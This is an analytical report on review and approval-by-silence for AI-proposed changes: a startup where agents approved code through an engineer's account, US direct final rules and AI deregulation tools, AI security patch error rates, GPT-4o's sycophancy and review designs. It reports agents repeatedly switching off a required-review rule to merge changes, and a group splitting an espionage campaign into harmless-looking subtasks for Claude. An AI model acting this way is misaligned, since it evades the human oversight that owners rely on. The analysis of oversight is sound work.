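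*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes the opposite problem at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit analysis software. Manji was the technical lead of a team of three engineers and ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through a personal GitHub account. The company was preparing for a security audit and wanted to be able to show that someone other than the author had approved every change.

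GitHub began enforcing that rule on the project's main code on 3 October 2026. Over the next two weeks, excluding routine bot updates, the team merged 263 changes, all with a valid approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. Of those 71, 57 also showed signs that an agent had helped write them. An auditor would see these as ordinary cases of one colleague checking another's work.

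Manji had allowed the agents to use the account and had set up the process so that one agent reviewed an engineer's change, confirmed that the tests had passed and submitted the approval. Manji made some of the decisions and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which, so nobody can now say how many of the 71 changes a person had decided to accept.

The other 192 approvals came from the two engineers' accounts, and 185 of them were for changes that Manji's agents had submitted. One engineer told Manji, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line" (the diff is the list of changed lines). This engineer had AI agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. A human did make the decision, but may not have caught problems that the agents missed.

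Both engineers said review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside it. One ran a test five times and it failed three times, although the automated check had passed. They saw little value in reading a change on its own or confirming what the tests had already shown.

The rule changed behaviour. Before it took effect, most changes went in without anyone else's approval. Agents could get round it, though, because an account that could approve changes could also switch the rule off. In late September and early October, before enforcement became continuous, they repeatedly switched it off for a few moments to merge particular changes, mostly under a declared emergency.

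The 27% can't be generalized to other companies because it comes from one small company over a few weeks, where Manji both ran the process and managed the two engineers who answered the questions. But any team whose agents work through people's accounts could have the same gap in its records. Since September 2026, GitHub has also let its AI reviewer give approvals that count towards the number a project requires, although these appear under the reviewer's own name.

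### What a recorded approval proves

Even before coding agents arrived, approval was often weak evidence of careful review. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) examined pull requests in five large software projects and found that 64.7% had reviews without comments. In a manual check, superficial reviews were 3.5 times as common among reviews without comments as among those with them. But projects did not reopen the related issues significantly more often when reviews had no comments, so many of these approvals may have been justified.

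Authors were also more likely to add code after approval when the review had no comments. If they do, the approval may not cover the merged version. Software can prevent this by cancelling an approval whenever the code changes. At Bashi AI, GitHub cancelled approvals on a quarter of the pull requests after the team began working under this rule. The new approval may mean little, though. One engineer said that approving again after an update that left the change itself untouched took "close to zero effort".

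An approval can also hide a reviewer's doubts. The same engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise have passed as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the team merged the changes without the fix.

A recorded approval proves that a particular account accepted a particular version of the code at a particular time. If only a human can use that account, it also proves that a human agreed to the change and can answer for it later, but not that the reviewer read the code. To show that, a project needs evidence the reviewer could hardly have produced without looking, such as the result of a test she ran herself or a record of how many planted errors she catches.

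## What happens when AI-drafted rules take effect unless someone objects?

Nobody has publicly identified an AI-drafted rule that took effect because no one objected. But it could easily happen in the United States, where federal agencies have a procedure that treats the public's silence as approval, and some now use AI to choose regulations for repeal, draft documents or sort public comments.

### How a direct final rule works

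A US agency that wants to make or repeal a regulation normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then publishes a final rule that responds to them. With a direct final rule, the agency publishes the final rule and asks for comments at the same time. The rule takes effect only if no "significant adverse comments" arrive, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure. Agencies sometimes do this when they consider the usual round of comments unnecessary. ACUS also notes that the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on federal rulemaking, doesn't mention direct final rules.

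The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes an ordinary proposal on the same day as the direct final rule. If a significant adverse comment arrives, the NRC can still go ahead by answering the comments in a later final rule, according to the NRC's *Direct Final Rule*.

A single significant comment can stop a direct final rule, whereas British MPs need a majority to annul an instrument. The NRC uses the ACUS definition of a significant comment, summarised in Federal Register (1996), which requires the commenter to explain why the rule would be inappropriate, or why it would be ineffective or unacceptable without a change. A commenter who wrote only "I oppose this" would fail that test, much as a veto without a technical reason fails at Apache.

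The agency that wrote the rule decides whether a comment meets the definition. In a rule rescinding old financial assistance regulations, the Department of Energy (2025) set a stricter standard than ACUS, saying that adverse comments must raise a serious issue about "each of the independent grounds for the rule", alone or in combination. If an agency repealed a regulation because it was both outdated and expensive, a comment proving that people still rely on the regulation might not count unless somebody also challenged the cost.

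### What became of the Energy Department's rules

On 16 May 2025, the Department of Energy published a batch of direct final rules and gave the public until 16 June to comment. Four of them would have rescinded civil rights and sex discrimination regulations. They drew tens of thousands of negative comments, according to E&E News' *DOE punts civil rights rules after public outcry*.

The Department of Energy had said it would withdraw such rules if it received significant adverse comments. In July it acknowledged receiving them, for example in *Rescinding New Construction Requirements Related to Nondiscrimination in Federally Assisted Programs* (2025), but it postponed the rules to September instead of withdrawing them. In September it postponed the new-construction rule by another 90 days and the education rule until 9 November. In December it postponed another rule, on general nondiscrimination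 requirements, for the third time. It also repeatedly postponed a rule on loans to minority businesses, moving its effective date to 9 March 2026.

The objections therefore delayed these rules for months but did not remove them. When an ally breaks silence at NATO, the draft normally goes back for negotiation. Here, the same text stayed in place with a new date, and its opponents had to keep watching for the next date.

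The Department of Energy responded to the comments on *Revisions to the Office of Hearings and Appeals Procedural Regulations* (2025) and moved the effective date to 13 August. It did the same for *Collection of Information Under the Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act* (2025) and *Rescinding Obsolete Financial Assistance Rules* (2025), which had drawn a single comment. The financial assistance rule had allowed the department to answer significant adverse comments in a new final rule instead of withdrawing the original.

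At least seven of the May rules drew comments that delayed them. The delay notices cover only rules that somebody commented on, so they can't show what share of the batch took effect without comment.

Two US agencies withdrew rules in 2026. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy used a direct final rule to attach expiry dates to its regulations because it considered the step uncontroversial and expected little comment. It then withdrew the rule and switched to the ordinary procedure. EconoTimes' *US nuclear regulator withdraws AP1000 certification renewal rule* (2026) reports that on 4 December the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew a rule renewing its certification of the AP1000 reactor design after an adverse comment on a companion proposal. Objections can stop a rule, and an agency can misjudge what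 the public will find uncontroversial.

### AI that picks rules to repeal

AI has no known link to the Energy Department's rules. The best-documented AI tool is SweetREX, built by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration set up to cut spending and regulation. DOGE planned to run about 200,000 federal regulations through it and expected to find about 100,000 that agencies could drop, according to a Washington Post report quoted in beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*.

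Records from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) show how staff were supposed to use the tool. It filled a spreadsheet with one section of regulation per row and recommended keeping or deleting each. Deletion was "the default case", according to HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026). Staff had to write three or four sentences to justify keeping a section that the tool would delete, but only one to justify deleting a section that it would keep.

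HUD staff had to mark each section "agree", "disagree" or "exclude", and policy and legal leads then had to sign off, so silence did not count as approval. But keeping a section against the tool's advice took more work than deleting one against its advice, and agreeing took the least work. Langmack's (2025) emails show that HUD staff received these instructions in May and June 2025, with spreadsheets for many of the department's offices. According to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, the tool was used for decisions on 1,083 sections in less than two weeks, or more than 100 per working day.

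The Treasury has also reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

### AI that drafts the text

SweetREX could turn the finished spreadsheet into a direct final rule and an ordinary proposal at the same time, for lawyers to edit. According to the HUD papers, the tool would supply both because the extra effort was minimal. Under those papers, staff were to recommend a direct final rule where significant adverse comment was "highly unlikely".

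The Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. According to ProPublica, its general counsel told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and said, "we want good enough." At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. One employee took this to mean that staff would be left to proofread. Gemini's sample document seemed to lack the text of the regulation.

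### AI that sorts the comments

Sorting public comments is the least controversial of the three uses, and agencies have used software for it for years. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation, recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now uses generative AI to analyse comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

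At the panel where Coglianese spoke, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that officials could tell an AI system to ignore comments they disliked, such as any that mentioned race. An honest sorting mistake could also let a direct final rule take effect, if the misfiled comment was the objection that should have stopped it. The Linux graphics fault reached users in a similar way, after Levin missed a reply.

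SweetREX was supposed to group hundreds of thousands of comments by argument within minutes, and staff would then choose which arguments to include in the final rule. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department employee said that reviewing comments often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted to issue quickly. If officials save most of that time, they will have read few of the comments themselves.

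### Why no known case is weak reassurance

In the cases closest to an AI-drafted rule taking effect by silence, a key fact is missing:

- At HUD, a source familiar with the records told FedScoop that they do not show whether the department wrote or rescinded any rule using SweetREX. HUD did not answer questions about the tool.
- The Department of Transportation had used AI to draft an aviation rule, a staff member told ProPublica, but the rule was still unpublished at the time.
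- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reportedly used SweetREX to write all of its deregulatory rules, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA*, which does not name the rules or say which procedure they followed.

Agencies do not disclose when they use AI on a particular rule, and readers can't reliably recognise AI-written text, according to an abstract by Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). The public would therefore probably not know if an AI-drafted rule had already taken effect because nobody objected.

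### How it could happen

In a hypothetical example, a housing regulation requires landlords of subsidised flats to test carbon monoxide alarms every year. The law behind it requires alarms but does not mention testing.

1. An AI tool flags the regulation as redundant because the law already covers alarms.
2. A staff member with 100 sections to review that day clicks "agree".
3. The tool drafts a direct final rule that describes the repeal as removing duplicate text. A lawyer corrects a citation and leaves the description alone.
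4. The agency publishes the rule with 30 days for comments, along with 60 other repeals.
5. A tenant writes that the alarm in her building failed its last annual test, so the tests are needed. A second AI tool files her letter under general complaints about landlords.
6. An official reads the summary, sees no significant adverse comment and lets the repeal take effect.

Three people handled the repeal, and each could say they had followed the procedure. The worst error was the description, "removes duplicate text", because it would give a safety expert little reason to read further.

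Under the ordinary procedure, the agency would have had to write a second document answering the comments, and the lawyer might have noticed the tenant's letter then. But an AI tool can write that document too. A post on the blog Notice & Comment describes a hypothetical in which HUD uses AI for the proposal, the comment analysis and the final rule, with a person reviewing each draft. The process might look more responsive than usual to outsiders, according to the post, because the agency could answer more comments individually.

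### Why the public's silence reveals less than a colleague's

A software maintainer belongs to the project and has agreed to receive its notices, but most tenants have never heard of the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. Under Simmons's conditions, tenants can't consent by silence to a repeal they don't know about.

The number of comments depends heavily on whether people have heard of the subject. In October 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked whether to keep a rule that makes companies hyperlink the exhibits in their filings. Five comments had arrived by the deadline (Gayed, 2026, *The SEC Asked Which Rules to Kill. Five People Answered*). The SEC's proposal to let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly had drawn more than 170,000 letters by August, 99.5% of them opposed (MLex, *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*).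 Neither was a direct final rule. We can't tell from the five comments whether other investors were content or had never seen the notice.

People who hear of a rule may not be able to write a comment the agency can use. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* explains that agencies want technical information rather than a tally of opinion, and that commenters are not a representative sample of the public. A tenant whose alarm failed, for example, may not know that the repeal of an alarm rule rests on a misreading of the law. Agency staff can ask a colleague whether she has checked the legal argument, but they cannot ask everyone who stayed silent.

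People who might object also have limited time. If a tenants' group has one lawyer who can check five rules a month, she can keep up with an agency that publishes five a month. If AI helps the agency publish 60, she can check about 8% of them. Landlords may have more lawyers, but they have little reason to object to a repeal that saves them money.

### The case for direct final rules

Many regulations contain wrong addresses, references to abolished offices and other mistakes that nobody would defend. When a direct final rule draws no objection, the agency avoids a second round of review by its own staff and other agencies. So this is a sensible way to correct a wrong address, whether a person or a machine found the mistake. AI could further reduce the work of making such corrections, and an error in one would usually do little harm.

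Courts can strike down a bad rule after it has taken effect. In another post on Notice & Comment, the group Governing for Impact argues that AI-written rules with only cursory human review would face significant legal obstacles. Courts expect an agency to connect its evidence to its decision, and a challenger can attack weak reasoning without proving that AI wrote it. But Dooling points out that people can't challenge the improper use of AI unless they know about it. A challenger also has to notice the rule, find a lawyer and pay for the case, which tenants are less likely to manage than a large company.

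An agency can also restore a regulation it repealed by mistake. This works well for paperwork requirements, but writing or revising a complex regulation can take months or years, and the alarms might go untested in the meantime.

The defence is stronger if someone has to confirm that no one objected. In *Comment from Jeffrey S. Lubbers*, Lubbers (2024) suggested that agencies publish a notice whenever a direct final rule draws no significant adverse comments. As he understood it, the rule otherwise enters the official code automatically unless the agency withdraws it. The federal truck safety agency, FMCSA, already publishes a confirmation that gives the effective date, according to its *Direct final rulemaking procedures* (2010). Such a notice wouldn't show that the public had read the rule, but if it named the official who had checked the comments, the tenant would know whom to ask about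 her letter.

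## Should safety fixes proposed by AI go ahead if nobody objects?

If nobody objects, safety fixes proposed by AI should go ahead when waiting for explicit approval would do more harm than the extra faulty fixes approved by silence. This is often true of small fixes that a team can undo completely. Approval by silence is a poor default for serious fixes, because in most tests of AI-written security patches, roughly a fifth or more of those that passed the automatic checks were still wrong.

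### What waiting costs

Suppose the coding agent's upload fix closes a hole that lets attackers read other people's files. If the fix needs a sign-off and all four maintainers are busy for a week, attackers have another week to find the hole. A new feature could wait just as long without hurting anyone.

Delaying fixes has become more dangerous because attackers have AI too. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so projects need to release fixes faster. Anthropic makes a similar case in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its work with about 50 partners to find flaws using its model Claude Mythos Preview. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Many of the reports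 were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Madhavapeddy's argument also counts against the usual silence rule. If a project posts a security fix on a public mailing list and waits 72 hours for objections, attackers can use that time to work out what the fix repairs. Keeping the notice private means fewer people can object, and shortening the window gives reviewers less time to find a fault. An on-call maintainer who approves the fix within an hour is faster than either option.

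### Comparing delay with harm

A simple rule compares the two costs. Silence is better when

*w* × *d* > (*s* − *a*) × *p* × *H*

The left side is the expected loss from waiting for a sign-off, which would take *w* days longer than approval by silence. Here *d* is the expected loss for each day the flaw stays unfixed, whereas in earlier formulas it was the detection rate. The right side is the extra harm from faulty fixes that pass under silence but would not pass under sign-off. A share *p* of fixes are faulty, and each faulty fix does harm *H* if the team adopts it. The probability that a faulty fix passes is *s* under silence and *a* under sign-off.

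Suppose 5% of fixes are faulty, a faulty fix does $1 million of harm, and requiring a sign-off takes five days longer than approval by silence. In the earlier worked example, 84% of faulty changes passed when silence counted as approval and 65% passed when a sign-off was required. Approval by silence therefore adds 0.19 × 0.05 × $1 million = $9,500 of expected harm per fix. Requiring a sign-off does more expected harm overall only if the delay does more than $1,900 of harm a day.

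If attackers have a 1% chance each day of using the security hole and a break-in would cost $500,000, leaving it open has an expected cost of $5,000 a day, and the fix should go ahead if nobody objects. If the daily chance is 0.1%, the expected cost is $500 a day, and the team should wait for approval.

*H* is lower when a fix is easy to undo, because a faulty fix does less damage if the team soon removes it. The table gives the break-even for fixes that are hard to undo and fixes that are easy to undo, with everything else as before.

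| Share of fixes that are faulty | Hard to undo (*H* = $1 million) | Easy to undo (*H* = $50,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,900 a day | $95 a day |
| 20% | $7,600 a day | $380 a day |
| 50% | $19,000 a day | $950 a day |

Removing a faulty security fix also reopens the original hole, so *H* is rarely close to zero. And the fix will stay in place until somebody notices the fault.

The rule assumes that even a faulty fix closes the hole. If faulty fixes leave it open, adopting them early saves nothing, and the break-even rises from $1,900 to $2,000 a day when 5% are faulty, and from $19,000 to $38,000 when half are. The rule also leaves out sound fixes that reviewers reject or never get round to approving, which makes approval by silence look worse than it is. It doesn't account for the daily loss, which may jump once a flaw becomes public. Finally, the rule relies on averages, but a company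 that a $100 million loss would destroy shouldn't treat a 1% chance of it like a certain loss of $1 million.

The values of *s* and *a* are made up for this example, and their difference matters more than either value. If reviewers approve fixes without reading them, *a* rises towards *s*, and the right side of the rule falls towards zero. The team then waits five days for an approval that offers little more protection than silence.

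The AI system that proposes a fix shouldn't estimate *d*. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. About 91% were real, but the checkers agreed with the high or critical rating for only 62%. A team that relied on the model's ratings would often overestimate the harm of waiting.

### How often AI-written patches are wrong

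For AI-written security patches, 5% is probably too low for *p*. Much of the evidence goes back to the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked without human help on software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The systems found 54 and patched 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and the average time to patch a flaw at 45 minutes.

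At that speed, review can easily become the slowest step. But a patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. Zhang, Park and colleagues (*SoK*, 2026) ran two simpler AI tools on the same flaws and had experts inspect every patch that compiled, passed the project's tests and stopped the original crash. Of the patches inspected, 38% of one tool's and 46% of the other's were wrong. For two of the more accurate competitors, the comparable figures were 16% and 21%.

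Some of the wrong patches damaged something else. One stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours along edges. Another, meant to block a malicious file path, also rewrote harmless links while unpacking an archive. A patch to a program that reads PDF files only partly fixed the vulnerability because it left out a critical security setting.

Newer models did better on the same 63 flaws. Team Atlanta, which won the competition and whose members helped to write *SoK*, tested ten combinations of coding agent and model in February 2026. In Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), the best combination correctly fixed about 45 flaws, compared with 33 for a 2025 version of Claude Code. However, about 20% of the best combination's patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong.

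The team examined 145 wrong patches by hand. The most common fault, found in 55, was a change to the program's normal behaviour. Several agents, for example, added a check the program needed but also made the program stop early and skip later steps. A reviewer who looked only for the missing check would find it and might approve the patch. The upload fix has the same kind of fault.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder cases, choosing flaws whose cause lay outside the code that crashed. It checked each patch with several harmful inputs as well as ordinary ones. The three best agents stopped the original crash more than 97% of the time but properly solved only about half of the tasks.

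An AI agent's patch for mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, shows how a fix can hide a fault. One part of the program packed data incorrectly, and another part crashed when it tried to read the data. The agent added a check where the crash happened. That stopped the reported crash, but the program still packed the data incorrectly and could now give wrong answers without crashing. A team that adopted the patch would probably close the bug report and stop looking for the underlying fault.

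A study by the password-manager company 1Password had the worst results. According to eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, only 26% of the patches fixed the flaw completely without side effects. The study used two models and just six flaws, all complex, and the models sometimes received wrong information about a flaw's cause. 1Password acknowledges in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* that its cost limits and default settings may have worsened the tools' performance.

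These studies don't give a single error rate for AI patches. Team Atlanta's 20% is probably the best guide for a broad mix of flaws, although models have improved since February. The rate also depends on the kind of flaw. An executive at the security company Veracode told CyberScoop that software can easily patch SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. The executive said that fixing cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page, often takes a person or more context.

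### Where the patches wait

The programmes that send AI-written fixes to real projects have had people check them. Google's CodeMender is an AI agent that finds and repairs security flaws. Google DeepMind (2025) said in October that human researchers reviewed every CodeMender patch before sending it to a project, whose maintainers then decided whether to accept it. Projects had accepted 72 of the patches in six months, according to The Hacker News (2025). Maintainers will therefore accept AI-written security fixes, but this figure doesn't show how many patches the researchers rejected.

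Project Glasswing has mostly sent maintainers reports of flaws, far more than they can handle. About five months after the project began, the security company VulnCheck (2026) counted 202 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that maintainers had fixed and 2,096 that had been reported to them but, as far as Anthropic knew, not fixed.

A silence rule would not remove most of that delay. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) said that checking whether a report describes a real vulnerability takes hours to days, but fixing a confirmed one is usually quick. The reports rarely contain fixes. If an AI system supplied a fix with every report and silence counted as approval, curl could move faster, but mainly by skipping the assessment. Stenberg describes many AI reports as polished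 and technically correct but wrong about security.

Checking reports before they reach maintainers is a safer way to save maintainers' time. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Maintainers of large projects need the relief, since they ranked burnout as their top concern in a Linux Foundation survey reported by Zorz (2026) in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*.

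Companies repairing their own code move much faster than open-source projects. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to customers fixing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. These companies didn't need a rule that treats silence as approval, but the figure doesn't show how many of their patches were correct.

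### The protective update that crashed Windows

A reviewer may hesitate to object to a fix labelled "safety", because objecting means asking colleagues to leave a known danger in place. The label may also focus her attention on the danger rather than the fix's side effects. But in the study of agents' security-related pull requests described earlier, projects took longer over such changes and merged fewer of them. The greater risk may be that organisations give protective changes a faster route with fewer checks.

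CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, had such a route in July 2024. Its Falcon software runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Updates that added new attack methods for Falcon to look for skipped this staged release so that CrowdStrike could respond to threats quickly.

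On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out one of these faster updates, and it crashed millions of Windows devices around the world, as The Hacker News (2024) reported. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how:

1. The update told Falcon to compare 21 pieces of information with a pattern, but Falcon supplied only 20.
2. An automatic checker approved the update because it, too, assumed that there would be 21.
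3. Falcon tried to read the missing piece from memory that it should not have touched, and Windows crashed.

Four earlier updates of the same type had worked because they accepted any value for the 21st piece, so Falcon never had to read it. CrowdStrike released the faulty update partly because it trusted the checker and those earlier successes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). A person who had approved four harmless updates would have had much the same reasons to approve the next one.

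CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had not yet received it, but many of the others were crashing too often to download the correction, and people had to repair them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online. In the rule's terms, *H* was enormous even though CrowdStrike could undo the release quickly.

The CrowdStrike outage is not a test of AI-written fixes or of approval by silence, because the company's engineers wrote the update and nobody asked customers to object before a deadline. Requiring approval might not have prevented the outage. A reviewer could have read the whole update without finding the fault, because something was missing from Falcon's own code.

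A staged release would probably have helped more. CrowdStrike now sends these updates to a small group of machines first and checks for problems before moving on to larger groups. Customers can also decide where and when to install them. If the first group had contained 1% of the machines, and engineers had noticed the crashes before going further, the harm would have been about a hundredth as large. In the worked example, that would lower the break-even from $1,900 to $19 a day, as long as the staged release added little delay.

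### Fixes to AI systems themselves

A fix can also change an AI system's training, its instructions or the software that monitors it. Such a change can weaken an existing safeguard, as happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

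OpenAI reviewed the update before releasing it. The update scored well on the standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of this warning but explicitly decided to go ahead, so the failure was closer to a mistaken approval than to a change that went through because nobody objected.

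OpenAI has since promised to "explicitly approve model behavior for each launch". This approval adds little, since OpenAI had already decided to release the April update. OpenAI has also promised to block a launch over testers' impressions even when the numbers look good. This second promise matters more because it should catch more problems that nobody has learned to measure, although it may also delay some sound updates.

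Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. If an AI system had proposed the change to the instructions, there would have been a good case for adopting it unless someone on duty objected within the hour, because the harm was continuing and OpenAI could have easily reversed the change. A change to training is harder to judge, because its effects may appear only in combination with other changes. Restoring the old model also couldn't undo the effects of any bad advice that users had already followed.

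Changes to monitoring need particular care, even though a team can often reverse them in a minute. Suppose an AI system proposes that a monitor stop reporting one kind of warning because most of those warnings are false alarms. If the change also hides real misbehaviour, the team loses the warnings that would have led it to reverse the change, and the fault could last for months. Requiring approval is better here than approval by silence, unless a second monitor would still catch what the first one misses.

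### When AI does the research

AI systems can also do the research that leads to a safety fix, such as searching for security flaws. Anthropic's account of Project Glasswing describes how people review the flaws that AI finds. First, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw and reassesses its severity. If the flaw is real, they check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the maintainers.

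This review is slow, and Anthropic has not applied it to every finding. At some maintainers' request, it had passed on 1,129 findings without checking them. That is reasonable when maintainers have asked for the findings and will check them themselves, but it moves the work to people who may already have too much.

Security research is relatively easy to review because a person can often run the program and watch it crash. Research into an AI model's behaviour may offer no such direct check. Suppose an AI system reports that a new training method makes a model more honest, and recommends using it. A reviewer can repeat the experiment, but she also has to judge whether the test measures honesty. If the same AI system designed both the method and the test, it may have overlooked the same problem in both. Repeating OpenAI's standard tests on the April update would have produced the same good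 scores, because none of them measured sycophancy.

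## Which review designs hold up for AI-proposed changes?

The designs with the best support are naming one reviewer for each change, having an AI system check the change first, and releasing it in stages. Most of the evidence comes from settings other than the review of AI-written code, and some designs are supported only by analogy. Projects can test whether a design works for them by planting faults and counting how many their reviewers catch.

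### Naming one reviewer

Software can assign each change to one person instead of notifying a group, so that four maintainers don't each leave the reading to the other three. In the Meta experiment, this made reviews faster, but nobody measured whether people caught more faults. If assigning one person raised the share of changes read in the earlier example from 40% to 70%, which is a guess, reviewers under a silence rule would stop 14 of 50 faulty changes instead of 8.

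The main drawback is that the best reviewers get too much work. Rigby and colleagues cite research on open-source projects in which a fifth of the reviewers did about 80% of the reviews. In a separate experiment with 28,000 authors, they moved less busy people up the list of suggested reviewers. The workload of the person at the top of the list fell by about 18%, and reviews took as long as before. Authors often passed over someone who had time but didn't know the code, which limits how far a project can spread the work.

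Under a silence rule, the waiting period should also pause while the named reviewer is on holiday. Otherwise, a change could be approved because the one person responsible was away.

### Counting silence only after proof of reading

A project could accept silence as approval only from a reviewer who has shown she read the change. For the upload fix, she might have to answer an automated question such as "What happens now if someone uploads a 10-gigabyte file?" If nobody answers before the deadline, the change is not merged. This prevents the worst failure of a silence rule, in which a change is merged because nobody opened the message.

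The only support for this design is by analogy. The closest evidence comes from the blank audit forms, which asked customers to fill in the balance themselves. Somebody also has to write a good question, and an agent that forgot about the size limit is unlikely to ask about it. Even with a good question, a reviewer can pass it to another AI system. Recording how long she had the page open is easier, but she may not have been reading it.

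A reviewer who has read the change and answered the question could approve it with one more click, so the design has little advantage over a sign-off rule with the same question.

### Asking for the reviewer's own answer first

"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think before they can rely on a machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment in which 199 people made decisions about nutrition with help from a simulated AI. One design made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. People using these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately received a suggestion with an explanation.

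Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than people who don't, so the reviewers who most need help may benefit least.

For the upload fix, a maintainer would first read the bug report without the agent's description. She would write down which code should change and what must stay the same, such as the limit on file size. When she opened the change, she could compare it with her note and see that the size check was missing. If she hadn't thought of the limit, the exercise would not help. Writing the note might add five or ten minutes to each review, which is reasonable for login or payment code but excessive for a spelling correction.

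### Fewer decisions, and a limit on how many are open

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, perhaps partly because they read plans more closely. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a team at Google that also shifted its attention to larger decisions. One AI-assisted change was too large for any single reviewer to grasp, and splitting it made things worse because each part depended on the next and the third part's reviewer was in another time zone. The team stopped arguing about style in agent-written code and began reviewing the overall design. This is one team's experience, and Boonstra gives no measurements.

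Reviewing the steps together also guards against harm that isn't visible in any single step. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts how a hacking group had Claude break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents carried out. A reviewer who saw the subtasks one at a time might have approved them all.

But a plan leaves out details. An agent carrying out a sensible plan, such as "Accept file names with accents", could still remove the size check. So approval of a plan should cover only the files and behaviour that the plan names, and software should send any other change back to a reviewer.

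A limit on open proposals controls volume more directly. By default, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating the outside code a project uses, stops proposing routine version updates when five are open. To choose a limit, a team can multiply the number of changes it reads each week by the average wait it wants, in weeks. A team that reads 80 changes a week and wants an average wait of half a week would set a limit of about 40.

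Some details decide whether the limit works:

- Under a silence rule, a change should count as open until somebody has read it. If the count drops when the deadline passes, unread changes make room for more unread changes.
- The limit should apply to the whole project, because a developer can get round a limit per agent by starting more agents.
- It should cover the total number of changed lines as well, or agents may combine ten changes into one.
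- Urgent security fixes need reserved places.

The arithmetic shows that a limit can keep the queue short. The claim that reviewers then catch more faults is based on an analogy with the studies of time pressure.

### AI reviewers as a first filter

An AI reviewer can read every change, which people no longer can. It checks each change first and sends faulty ones back, so people spend their time on the rest. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated classifier stopped far more of the planted commands than the human testers did, though it did worse on agents' real mistakes.

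A reviewer built on the same model as the agent that wrote the code may make the same mistakes, because both had the same training. If the agent's code doesn't handle oversized files, the reviewer may miss the omission. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

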